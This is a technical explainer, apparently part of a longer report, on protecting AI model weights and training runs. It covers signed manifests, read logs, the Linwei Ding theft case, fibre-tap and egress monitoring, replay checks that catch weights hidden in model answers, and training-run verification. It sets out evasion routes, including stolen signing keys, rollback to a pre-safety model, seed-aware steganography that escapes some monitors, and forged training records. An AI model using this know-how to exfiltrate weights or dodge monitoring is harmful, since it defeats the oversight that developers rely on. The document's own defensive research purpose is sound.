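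If an intruder replaces weight shards but leaves the old manifest in place, the new shards don't match it and loading stops. If the intruder also writes a new manifest, the signature check fails because the intruder doesn't have the company's key. Signing with another key also fails, as long as the servers accept only signatures tied to the company's identity.

Now suppose the intruder has stolen the signing key. The new manifest matches the new shards and has a valid signature, so the servers load the poisoned model. Periodic checks will pass too if they take their reference hashes from the new manifest. The company has to rely on records that the signing key cannot alter:

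| Record | Signing key safe | Signing key stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest beside the weights | Reveals the swap | Does not reveal it |
| Manifest hash in the approval log | Reveals the swap | Reveals the swap |
| Storage server's own log of writes | Shows a write at 03:10 that no job explains | Shows the same write |
| Sigstore's public log | Has no entry for a new manifest | Shows an unexpected signature, if the servers accept only logged ones |

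The last row depends on how the company signs. A thief with a long-lived key can sign on a laptop without leaving a trace in any log. With Sigstore there is no long-lived key to steal, but an intruder can take over the account or training job allowed to sign. The servers would require proof that the signature is in the log, so the intruder would have to leave an entry there.

An intruder without the signing key could still replace the current model with an older one that the company signed, perhaps a version from before safety training. The signature and all the hashes would be valid. Servers can use the approval log to detect the swap, but only if they compare the manifest with the latest approval rather than any past one.

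Maruseac mentions a real case in which interns sabotaged a checkpoint belonging to other interns. The other interns' training job then restarted from the damaged checkpoint and produced a less accurate model. A signature check at the restart would have stopped the job, unless the saboteurs could also sign the altered checkpoint.

### Theft leaves every hash unchanged

Copying a file does not alter it, so someone can steal a company's weights while every check in the table passes. To detect theft, the company needs to know who has read the weights.

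Servers normally read the full weights when they start, so the number of full reads should match the number of starts. If 40 servers started last night and the storage system recorded 41 full reads, someone has to explain the extra read. A thief could instead read a few shards a day, so the company also needs running totals of what each account reads over weeks or months.

Encrypting the stored weights provides a second record, because a separate key service releases the decryption key only to approved machines and logs each release. A thief who copies the encrypted shards cannot use them without the key, so after a suspected theft, investigators can start with the list of machines and people that received it. The list does not show what happened to the weights after decryption, and someone could still get them out another way, for example by hiding them in the model's answers.

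Some copies of the weights leave protected storage for legitimate reasons, such as a move to another data centre. A log of these exports should record the destination, size, reason and who approved it. Otherwise, a theft may look like a legitimate transfer.

Limiting how many people and machines can decrypt the weights reduces the number of suspects and makes the logs easier to read. If a second person must approve exports and key releases, a thief needs an accomplice or a second stolen account. But a server that restarts overnight can't wait for two people to approve a key release, so companies have to let some automated accounts obtain keys on their own, which makes those accounts an obvious target.

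A decoy is a useless file made to look valuable, such as one named after an unreleased model but filled with random numbers. No job needs to read it, so any read deserves attention. Backup software that reads every file will trigger an alert unless the operator makes an exception for it, and a thief who can run jobs under the backup account can then read decoys without triggering one. An insider who knows which files are decoys will avoid them.

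### What the logs showed about Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer in Thiergart's talk, took documents about chips and cluster software rather than weights. His trial produced an unusually detailed public account of what the access records did and did not capture.

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres, with access to confidential material about them. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024), Ding copied material from internal documents into the Notes app on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Ding uploaded more than 500 files this way between May 2022 and May 2023.

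Google was logging employees' activity during this time. One system recorded about three trillion data points a day, and another tracked six million uploads and downloads, according to The Wire China, which reported on the trial. A member of Google's security team testified that the alarm for uploads relied on details such as a document's author or original folder, which Ding's way of copying removed. Google also compared the locations of badge scans and network logins. While Ding was in China, an intern scanned Ding's badge in California, and Google did not notice that the laptop was connecting from another country.

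In early December 2023 Google noticed a new upload of 66 files. An investigator interviewed Ding, who signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads. Later that month someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access within about an hour, and staff found the year of uploads when they searched his network history. The laptop's log also recorded Ding deleting thousands of PDFs the next morning and emptying the trash. The FBI later found more than 500 confidential files in the personal account, which independently confirmed Google's records.

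In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August but let the theft counts stand. To prove espionage, the prosecution had to show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. According to the judge's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the question was what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when the thefts took place. Part of the prosecution's evidence came from after that period, including his late 2023 application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, which the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* cites. The logs could not show whom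 he meant to benefit when he copied the files, even though they could date the copying precisely.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The restitution was nearly $190,000, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October, while Ding was appealing, the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

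Ding's method would be a poor way to steal weights. A terabyte is too much data to paste into a notes app, and a thief would have to move far more data than a few hundred PDFs hold, either in one large transfer or in many small ones over a long time.

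## How can data centre links be watched for interference and theft?

Stolen weights have to leave over a data centre's links unless a thief carries out a disk. An attacker on a link can also alter or block the data it carries. Links between chips carry the adjustments that servers exchange during training, links between sites carry checkpoints and copies of the weights, and outbound links carry answers to users. Operators can encrypt the traffic, monitor the cable and record how much data each machine sends and where it goes, but each measure works better on some links than on others.

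### Links between chips

A modern training chip can exchange more than a terabyte of data per second with its neighbours. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading this data. To detect changes, the sender must also add a short tag to each message, a keyed checksum like the one in Schneier and Kelsey's logs. The receiver rejects any message whose tag is wrong. The tag also covers a sequence number, so the receiver notices when someone resends an old message.

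A wrong authentication tag is stronger evidence of tampering than a failed checksum. Network hardware adds a checksum to every message to catch bits that flip by chance. An attacker who alters a message can compute a correct checksum for it, but can't compute a correct tag without the secret key. A message with a correct checksum and a wrong tag therefore points to an attacker, a faulty switch, or two ends that hold different keys after a failed key change. Operators should log these failures separately from ordinary transmission errors.

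MACsec, the common standard for encrypting Ethernet links, adds up to 32 bytes to each message. That is less than 1% of a 4,096-byte message, but it can make a 64-byte message 50% longer. The added delay depends on the hardware. Chips within one server often communicate over the chipmaker's proprietary links, which an operator can encrypt only if the chipmaker has built in support.

A valid tag shows only that the sender had the key. A compromised server has the key, so it can send false data with valid tags. The operator would have to repeat part of the training computation to detect the false data.

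Cables between racks are short and indoors, so staff can inspect them. Optical receivers measure how much light arrives, and a drop may mean a dirty connector, a bent cable or an added device. Traffic records have to come from switches or network cards, because training traffic mostly bypasses the servers' operating systems. A training job has a regular traffic pattern, so a server stands out if it suddenly starts sending data to an office network, but not if it sends corrupted data to the servers it usually communicates with.

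### Links between sites

Fibre between data centres can run for hundreds of kilometres through ducts that the operator does not guard. Encryption matters most here, and the draft *SL5 Standard* requires it. But someone who only copies the encrypted light changes no message, so every authentication tag stays valid, and the operator has to look for the physical tap to detect the copying.

*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) divides attacks on fibre into disruption and eavesdropping. An eavesdropper has to get some light out of the fibre, so less reaches the far end. If a tap takes 10% of the light, the signal drops by about 0.46 decibels, as much as it loses over roughly two kilometres of ordinary fibre. A tap that takes less light is harder to tell from normal drift.

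A reflectometer can locate the loss by sending short pulses of light into the fibre and timing what scatters back. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres per second in glass, so an echo that returns after 100 microseconds comes from 10 kilometres away. According to *Optical Network Digital Twin* (2026), this method locates losses and reflections to about a metre. A bend usually shows up as a loss without a reflection, while a new connector or an inserted device often causes both. Every line has old splices and connectors, so the operator needs a reference measurement taken when the line was known to be good.

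Reflectometers measure their own pulses, not the power of the data signal, so they can miss someone who injects interfering light. According to *Leveraging Digital Twin Technologies* (2026), reflectometry also requires a separate device for each amplifier along the line. A newer technique uses the data signal that arrives at the far end to reconstruct the loss along the whole route, and covers several amplified stretches at once.

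Ordinary receivers can help detect disruption. *Explainable and Resilient ML-Based Physical-Layer Attack Detectors* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers interfered with two 200-gigabit channels in a test network of ten fibre links. They trained detectors on the receivers' measurements, including signal power and noise.

Receivers can also track polarisation, the direction in which the light wave oscillates, which changes when someone moves or squeezes the fibre. False alarms are likely because many other things also change it. *Impact of Terminal Noise on Polarization Rotation Vector for Sensing Applications* (2026) lists temperature, mechanical vibration and random drift in the fibre, and notes that the same measurements can pick up earthquakes along undersea cables more than 9,000 kilometres long.

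A precise alarm can show where and when a link was disturbed, but not why or by whom. Suppose a fibre link goes dark for four minutes at 03:10, then comes back with a small new signal loss and a reflection at kilometre 10. Someone may have cut the fibre to insert a device, but a repair crew would leave the same trace. The operator has to check the maintenance records and send someone to inspect the site.

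Traffic records from both sites should show the same amount of data crossing the link. A mismatch may mean that traffic was lost or injected, but a passive tap leaves both records unchanged.

### Outbound links

To detect a thief who controls a server and is sending weights out, the operator has to look at where data goes and how much of it there is. Neither monitoring the fibre nor encrypting traffic helps, because the thief can use the same line as everyone else and an encrypted, authenticated connection.

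Routers can keep flow records, which summarise each connection without storing its contents. One might look like this:

```
02:14:07 to 02:31:40   10.4.7.21 -> 203.0.113.9   port 443   412 GB
```

If the router is trustworthy, this is good evidence that 412 gigabytes went from that server to that address in about 17 minutes. It does not show whether the data was weights, video or a legitimate backup. It also does not identify the recipient, since the address may belong to a rented machine that passed the data on.

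Busy routers often record only a sample of packets, such as one in a thousand. Sending a terabyte takes about 700 million packets of 1,500 bytes, so the sample is practically certain to include some of them. But a transfer of 100 packets has about a 90% chance of having none of its packets recorded. Sampled flow records can therefore help rule out a bulk theft over the recorded links, but not the theft of a password or an encryption key.

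### Making the transfer take too long

The size of the weights gives the defender an advantage that someone guarding emails or source code lacks. In the simplest case,

T = S / R

where T is the time a thief needs, S is the size of the weights and R is the rate at which data can leave without anyone stopping it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt proposed using this fact in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If the hardware caps all outbound traffic, even an attacker who controls every server behind the cap cannot exceed it. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, worked out that two terabytes would take 2,000 days at one gigabyte a day.

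A longer theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed probability p of detection per day, so the chance of completing a T-day theft undetected is (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1%, a ten-day theft succeeds about 90% of the time, and a 200-day theft about 13%. A real security team's chance of detection would vary from day to day, but the formula shows why slowing a thief down is worth the effort.

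Brown and colleagues also showed that S can be smaller than the full size of the files. They shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model 16-fold and restored most of its performance with some further training. An operator who bases a limit on the full size may therefore have much less time than planned.

R can't be lower than the traffic that customers need. Rinberg's 2026 post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte in size, so a limit just high enough for normal service would protect the weights for about one day. A commenter put both figures at 1 to 10 terabytes, counting the text per data centre. A company can set a limit for each site, but it also has to add up the traffic from all of them, because an intruder with access to several sites could take a different part of the weights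 from each.

Compressing honest answers before they pass the limit can lower R. In the post's tests, a language model compressed chat text to 18% of its original size, and versions adapted to particular topics reached 9%. With these ratios, the one day becomes roughly five and ten days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes a more extreme method, in which only ten yes-or-no answers leave the protected system and a weaker model outside uses them to improve its own response. This closed 23–72% of the performance gap between the weaker model and the stronger one inside on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones, so it is not yet reliable enough for customers.

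Anthropic has deployed outbound limits. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", egress being another word for outbound traffic.

Logs also use outbound capacity when a company sends them elsewhere for safekeeping. In a discussion of *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, one reply recommends tightly restricting the amount and variety of log data that leaves a secure environment. Sending only a log's signed tree heads, which are tiny, would fit that restriction better than sending every entry.

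### Replaying the model's answers

Limits on outbound data treat all data alike, so they have to be set as if every byte of an answer could be stolen. If the operator can show that most of an answer is what the model should have produced, a thief can hide much less data in it. A filter that flags implausible text can catch weights sent openly, but not weights hidden in answers that read normally. Rinberg and colleagues instead check each word against what the model should have produced.

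Their method relies on the way a model writes. At each position, the model gives a score to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, in its vocabulary. The serving software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A computer generates these random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should always give the same answer. The check then works as follows:

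1. The gateway between the serving machines and the users logs each input, output and seed, together with the versions of the model and the code.
2. An isolated server with a trusted copy of the model picks a random sample of these records.
3. It feeds the prompt and the whole answer through the model once and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. It scores any differences, and the security team investigates if they are larger or more frequent than expected.

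The isolated server checks the existing text in a single pass rather than generating a new answer, in which one differing token would change everything after it. Checking also processes about three to ten times as many tokens per second as generation does.

Honest servers also produce some differences. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens have nearly the same total, rounding can change which one is chosen. When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, about 95% of the points in the resulting texts had only one continuation. For a Llama model they ran themselves, the figure was 99.8%.

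The detector therefore estimates how likely an honest server with this seed would be to pick the logged token, given normal rounding differences. If the estimate is above a threshold, the token counts as safe. Below the threshold, it counts as suspicious if the model ranked it among the top candidates, and dangerous otherwise. The detector also uses the ranking because the estimate alone gave about 0.1% of honest tokens from one model the worst possible score.

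Rinberg and colleagues counted how many tokens the detector would accept at each position. A thief can convey nothing where it accepts only one token, and at most log₂ k bits where it accepts k, so four acceptable tokens allow two bits. The sum over all positions is an upper limit on how much data any method can hide in the choice of tokens, including methods not yet invented.

The tests covered two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chats with up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, hidden information could make up at most 0.5% of the traffic, which would slow theft by a factor of more than 200. With 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, at most 5 gigabytes could then contain stolen data, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. In further tests,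 prompts of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the detector slightly.

The false-positive rate appears to be about 0.01% of tokens. The paper's abstract gives 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, and its graphs plot the rate in per cent. Even 0.01% would produce many false flags on a busy service, because an honest answer of 500 tokens would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one flagged token.

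The operator can replay a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100, though the detector still has to flag them.

### Checking for a changed model

The same replay can reveal that a server is running the wrong model. This helps detect intruders who change the weights in a server's memory after the signature check, because the isolated server does not rely on the suspect machine to report its own state.

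Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed the scoring method with Rinberg's team and tested it on three models run with several deliberate errors, collecting about a million tokens for each setup. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the correct model from one whose weights were stored with four bits per number. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect. A variant that compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit version, but the serving software has to compute and send these fingerprints.

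Detection was harder when the honest servers used different types of chips, because their normal differences were larger. With mixed chips, the standard score did not detect a small change in the randomness of Qwen3-30B-A3B's word choice. An operator with a mixed cluster should compare each server with a reference on similar hardware where possible. The experiments did not include a model with a backdoor, so it is unclear how well the method would detect one that behaves normally until its trigger appears.

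Karvonen and colleagues say such checks are meant to catch bugs like one at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone found it. They released software that works with unmodified vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Outsiders can use it on open models, but a company that keeps its weights secret has to run the check itself or give the weights to someone it trusts.

### What the bound depends on

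The limit of 0.5% holds only if every answer is in the log exactly as the user received it. Rinberg and colleagues assume an append-only, tamper-evident log and suggest using a Merkle tree. A compromised server that wrote its own log could record a harmless answer and send a different one, so the gateway must do the logging and be outside the intruder's control.

This assumption can be tested with flow records. The total size of the logged answers should match the outbound traffic, after allowing for encryption and formatting. The match has to be close, because if a 1% difference is ignored, 10 of the 1,000 gigabytes could leave unlogged every day, twice as much as the replay check allows.

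The bound also assumes there are no side channels, meaning signals outside the text, such as the timing of a reply. This is the hardest assumption to verify, because nobody can list every property of a system that an outsider might observe. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace, evening out their lengths and running sensitive jobs on separate machines. These measures reduce the risk but make the service slower or more expensive.

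As with spot checks of tree heads, anyone under suspicion must be unable to predict which answers the isolated server will replay, so the server has to choose its sample on a machine that the intruder cannot read or influence.

The paper is inconsistent about who may set the seeds. Its threat model lets outside attackers choose them, but an appendix warns that the guarantees weaken sharply if an attacker can influence the randomness. Operators should therefore not let users set seeds.

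The isolated server needs its own copy of the weights, which makes it another target. It can be slow and almost entirely disconnected, because it only has to send out its verdicts. The experiments left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up serving by having a small model draft text for the large one to check. An operator who uses it would have to adapt the replay and measure again how much honest output differs from it.

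The 200-day estimate assumes the weights are sent at full size. If a thief could first shrink them 16-fold, as Brown and colleagues did with their small model, the theft would take less than two weeks at the same rate.

### Separating theft from noise

Rinberg and colleagues left open how an operator should combine the scores of many tokens into one alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) took up this problem in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier paper.) They first tried the simplest rule, an alarm at the first dangerous token. In series of 250 answers, this rule raised a false alarm on at least 98% of the honest series for every model. It also missed all attacks by an intruder who did not know the seed. This does not refute the original bound, because the rule ignored tokens that the detector had marked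 as only suspicious, but it shows that operators cannot use the dangerous-token flag alone as an alarm.

Their alternative collects evidence over many answers. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a difference larger than a set size, and 0 otherwise. The operator measures in advance how often this happens in honest answers, and q is a cautious upper estimate of that rate. The monitor chooses λ from earlier answers, and a larger λ makes the score react more strongly. With q = 0.02 and λ = 10, an answer with a large difference multiplies the score by 10.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. On honest traffic, the score stays level or falls on average. If large differences keep appearing more often than q, the score grows quickly.

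The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. The probability that honest traffic ever reaches this score is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 1 in 200 for an error in estimating q limits the overall probability of a false alarm to 1%. The monitor runs seven versions with different size limits and averages their scores, so the operator does not have to choose a limit in advance.

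In the tests, this monitor raised no false alarms and caught every attack by an intruder without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knows the seed can stay closer to the honest differences. The last column of the table shows how often the monitor caught such an intruder within 250 answers, at the highest rate of theft tested for each model.

| Model | Honest tokens that differ on replay | Honest answers with at least one difference | Intruder with the seed caught |
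|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 1.7% |

The intruder could hide most easily in the two models that showed the most differences without tampering. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and a small rounding difference may change which part they use. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause. If it is, many operators would face the same problem, because many large models use this design.

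On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder could send about 0.03 bits per token without being detected. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take some 260 trillion tokens, or about three years for a service that produces a terabyte of text a day at four bytes per token. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or some thirty answers of the length in the test. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key, so slowing down outbound traffic does not replace strict control over keys.

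The monitor also needs a period when the operator knows that the servers are honest, so that it can measure q. If an intruder is already present during that period, the baseline will include the intruder's effects. A new model, chip type or software version, or a change in what users ask, can alter the honest differences, and the operator then has to measure them again.

Checking every user's conversations for signs of theft raises privacy concerns. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, and looking more closely only when a count passes a limit. After a flag, the operator can first slow down the affected account, then isolate the server, and compare users, chips and software versions to find what the flagged answers have in common.

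There is little public evidence that replay is in regular use. Rinberg et al. thank a colleague for insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings" but do not name a company. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes another way to check a sample of a model's calculations, tested on models of up to 70 billion parameters. TrueOpen employees wrote the paper, and the company has a commercial interest in the method because it plans to use it in its own network for serving models.

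## How can interference with a training run be detected?

Network records may not reveal an attempt to damage a training run, because the attacker may only need to change a line of code on one server, whereas stealing weights requires moving a lot of data.

To find out whether a checkpoint was right when the software saved it, an investigator has to repeat the recorded steps from an earlier checkpoint and see whether they lead to the later one. There is no reference hash to compare it with, because nobody can know the hash of the weights at step 50,000 before the cluster has computed that step. Training the model a second time would not supply one, because a run that starts from different random weights ends in a different, equally valid model, and rounding can make even two runs with the same start drift apart. A hash taken during the run shows only whether anyone changed the checkpoint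 later.

### What the log has to hold

| Record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the training data, and the order in which the run used it | The same examples in another order give different weights |
| Hashes of the code, including libraries and drivers | A changed library can alter every calculation |
| Settings, such as the batch size and how the job is split across chips | They determine the size of each step and the order of the sums |
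| Random seeds | They fix the starting weights and every later random choice |
| The type of each chip, and which machine did which part | Chips round differently, and a fault has to be traced to a machine |
| Hashes of the checkpoints | They give the replay a start and an end that nobody can change unnoticed |

The checkpoint has to include the state of the optimiser, the part of the software that turns each measured error into a change to the weights. The optimiser keeps running averages from earlier steps, so a replay that starts from the weights alone immediately diverges from the original run.

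*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a similar but longer list for replaying a model's answers and warns that even a complete record does not guarantee an identical result. But the record makes known differences visible, so an investigator can work out why a replay failed.

In most training software, the order of the data depends on the number of machines, so it changes if a server fails and the job continues on fewer. This makes the order harder to record. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by computing the order only from the seed and the list of data files, so that any number of machines, including one, reads the same text in the same order.

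The trainer has to commit to these records before anyone chooses which parts to check. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer posts the full plan of a run in advance. After each pass through the data, the trainer hashes the checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A random draw then picks segments to check, and the trainer can delete the rest. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that this cuts storage 5- to 17-fold. They have not built the public log that the design relies on. A company that may have to investigate a run months later should delete less, since it can't know which segments it will need.

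### From dataset to finished model

A run is one stage of several, and an attacker could swap the dataset before it or the model after it. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, designed a record that links the stages:

1. Software beside the training job hashes everything that goes into a stage and everything that comes out.
2. The stage runs in a protected area of the processor, and the hardware measures which software is running there.
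3. At the end, the recording software signs the hashes, the settings and the hardware's measurements together.
4. The next stage checks this record and includes its hash in its own.

Anyone can follow the hashes from the finished model back to the data, and a skipped stage leaves a gap. The records go into a Merkle tree, using a version of Sigstore's public log software extended for this purpose. In preliminary tests that adapted existing language models to narrower tasks, recording slowed training by less than 8%.

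The prototype's protection covers the main processor, but large models do most of their arithmetic on separate AI chips. Spoczynski and colleagues say that weak support for attesting these chips is an open problem. Atlas can therefore show which dataset a job took in and which model it produced, but it does not check the arithmetic in between.

### Proof-of-learning

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a check on the arithmetic of training. They wanted to let developers prove ownership of a model by showing that they had done the work of training it. The developer saves checkpoints and records the data used between them. A verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from one to the next, and measures how far the result is from the recorded checkpoint.

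Nguyen and colleagues express the difference as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the starting weights, w′ the recorded end and ŵ the end that the replay reaches. A perfect match gives 0. If the trainer skipped the work and recorded the starting weights again as the end, e is 1. Rounding keeps honest segments slightly above 0, so the verifier has to accept some error.

Researchers soon found ways to forge such a record. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, a 2023 conference paper, summarise the published attacks:

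- A forger invents a series of checkpoints and then constructs training data that pushes the weights from each one to the next, so a replay succeeds.
- A forger picks "random" starting weights that already lie close to the finished model.
- A forger falsifies only a modest share of the checkpoints and relies on the verifier being able to afford few replays.
- A forger glues the beginning of one run to the end of another and never declares the data that the second run used before the join.

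All four assume the trainer controls the whole record. An outside intruder who changes a few servers has less control over it, because other machines keep writing the log. An employee who runs the job may be able to do what the forgers did.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues took on the harder task of verifying exactly which data produced a model. To guard against invented data, they don't let the trainer choose the order of the data. The trainer hashes the whole dataset, adds a short random number and uses the result as the seed for both the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character in the dataset changes the order completely, so a forger cannot invent data to fit weights that depend on that order.

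Their second tool uses a side effect of training. A model does unusually well on text it has just seen, and the advantage fades as training goes on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = average error on unseen examples − error on d

If the declared data is real, M for each segment should on average peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that segment. Calculating M requires running the model but not training it, so a verifier can test a small sample from every segment. With 1% of the examples, the new tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

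They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens, saved 18 checkpoints and simulated several kinds of cheating:

| What the trainer hides | Result |
|---|---|
| Two runs glued together | The weights jump at the join, and the later run shows no trace of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The peak in M is missing |
| Skipping part of the declared data | Detectable even when only 5% was missing |
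| Training on extra, undeclared data | M shows nothing, but large additions move the weights suspiciously far |

The method is weakest in the last row, which matters most for sabotage. A verifier can't test for examples they don't know about. Choi and colleagues say their method misses small additions in a few segments and cannot yet detect backdoors. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, because the data does not exist in advance. This gap has become more serious since 2023 because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in the later stages of training.

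### Replaying a step exactly

Later work has returned to replay and tried to remove the rounding differences that forced verifiers to accept some error. These differences arise because the order of addition can change a rounded result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two answers when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then rounds 1.008 up to 1.01. Training consists largely of long sums, and different chips split them up differently.

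One remedy is to make a cluster's results reproducible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure. Determinism is enough for a company that checks its own runs on the same kind of machine, but another type of chip may still give a different result.

Donaghy and colleagues at the AI company Gensyn wrote software that adds numbers in the same order and rounds them the same way on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. They used it to train a model of 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, running 48 Nvidia chips for 29.5 days. They published a hash for every step and a full checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can load a checkpoint on a single machine, redo the cluster's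 work for a step piece by piece, and compare the resulting hash with the published one. One machine could not feasibly repeat the whole run, so they want many people to check different steps.

On six servers, their software took about five times as long as ordinary optimised software. Hashing the state at every step, which was not part of that comparison, cut the speed by a further 22%, though they expect to remove most of this slowdown by hashing on the AI chips. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run won't pay five times as much to audit it.

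*Hawkeye* (2026) describes a way to verify training computations without changing the original training software. The method uses an ordinary processor to reproduce the exact results of an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications, the main operation in training. The log must record which chip did the work, because the verifier needs to know this. Matrix multiplication is only part of a training step, and an auditor also needs the order in which the cluster combined the results from different chips.

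Without exact replay, a verifier must accept some error, and a saboteur can hide changes within it. Nguyen and colleagues set the limit on this error, e, by replaying honest segments. For an image classifier, rounding varied so much that the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one test, they checked a segment in which the trainer had stopped after 35 of 50 steps. The segment passed because its error was 0.58 and the limit for that run was 0.65.

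### How many segments to replay

A company that can afford to replay only part of a run has to consider how widely an attacker may have interfered with it. If it divides the run into N segments, of which m are altered, and replays k at random, it finds at least one altered segment with a probability of about

1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ

provided that every altered segment fails its replay. With 1,000 segments, of which 10 are altered, replaying 100 gives a probability of about 65%. Replaying about 260 raises it to 95%. If only one segment is altered, replaying 100 finds it with a probability of 10%, and reaching 95% takes 950 replays, which is nearly the whole run again.

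Nguyen and colleagues tested this in 2,700 training runs on small models of up to 500,000 parameters. Replaying ten random segments caught every run in which they had flipped the direction of some adjustments or corrupted the declared training data, since such changes affect every segment. When a trainer had skipped the last 10% of a run and invented the record for it, 31–49% of runs escaped detection, depending on the type of model. The formula predicts at most 35%, and the excess came almost entirely from chance in which segments were drawn. No run escaped when the trainer had invented half of it.

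They also tested whether statistics that the training software can report at every step could reveal interference with less computation. One statistic measures how strongly the adjustments to the weights agree in direction. If a saboteur reverses a share s of the adjustments, it falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its normal value. Reversing 30% lowers it to 16%, which is easy to notice, but reversing 10% lowers it only to 64%, and an alarm based on this statistic missed all such runs for two of the three types of model. None of the statistical detectors they tried could reliably tell an invented record from a real one, because the forger had copied the statistics from genuine training.

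Replay can also fail if the verifier picks segments during the run and reveals them one by one, because the trainer can cheat freely after seeing the last pick. The verifier must also check that the end of each segment matches the start of the next. Otherwise, the trainer can present segments from an honest run and hand over a different model. This check requires only hashes, so a company can do it for the whole run.

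Random replay works worst against a backdoor planted in one segment. An investigator can improve the odds of finding it by first replaying segments that look suspicious, such as those with a sudden jump in the model's error, an unexplained restart or a login that no task accounts for. Some segments should still be chosen at random, because an attacker may know what the company considers suspicious.

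### Sabotage or a faulty chip?

A failed replay shows that something went wrong, which happens often in large runs. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or nearly eight a day, and attributed almost four fifths of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. In a smaller run, Donaghy and colleagues spent 1.7 of their 29.5 days on failures and other engineering problems.

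Silent data corruption is harder to notice than a crash, because a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error and training continues with it. Meta attributed six of its interruptions to this cause, about one every nine days. In its report on the first Gemini models, Google expected such events to affect training every week or two. These figures include only corruption that somebody noticed or predicted.

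Silent corruption resembles careful sabotage, since in both cases one machine occasionally contributes wrong numbers while the rest of the cluster runs normally. If the company can replay a step exactly, it can narrow down the cause by repeating the step on a clean machine with the approved software and then on the original machine:

| Clean machine | Original machine | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
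| Matches the log | Not needed | The computation was right, so look at the data and settings |
| Differs from the log | Gives the logged result again | A faulty chip or altered software |
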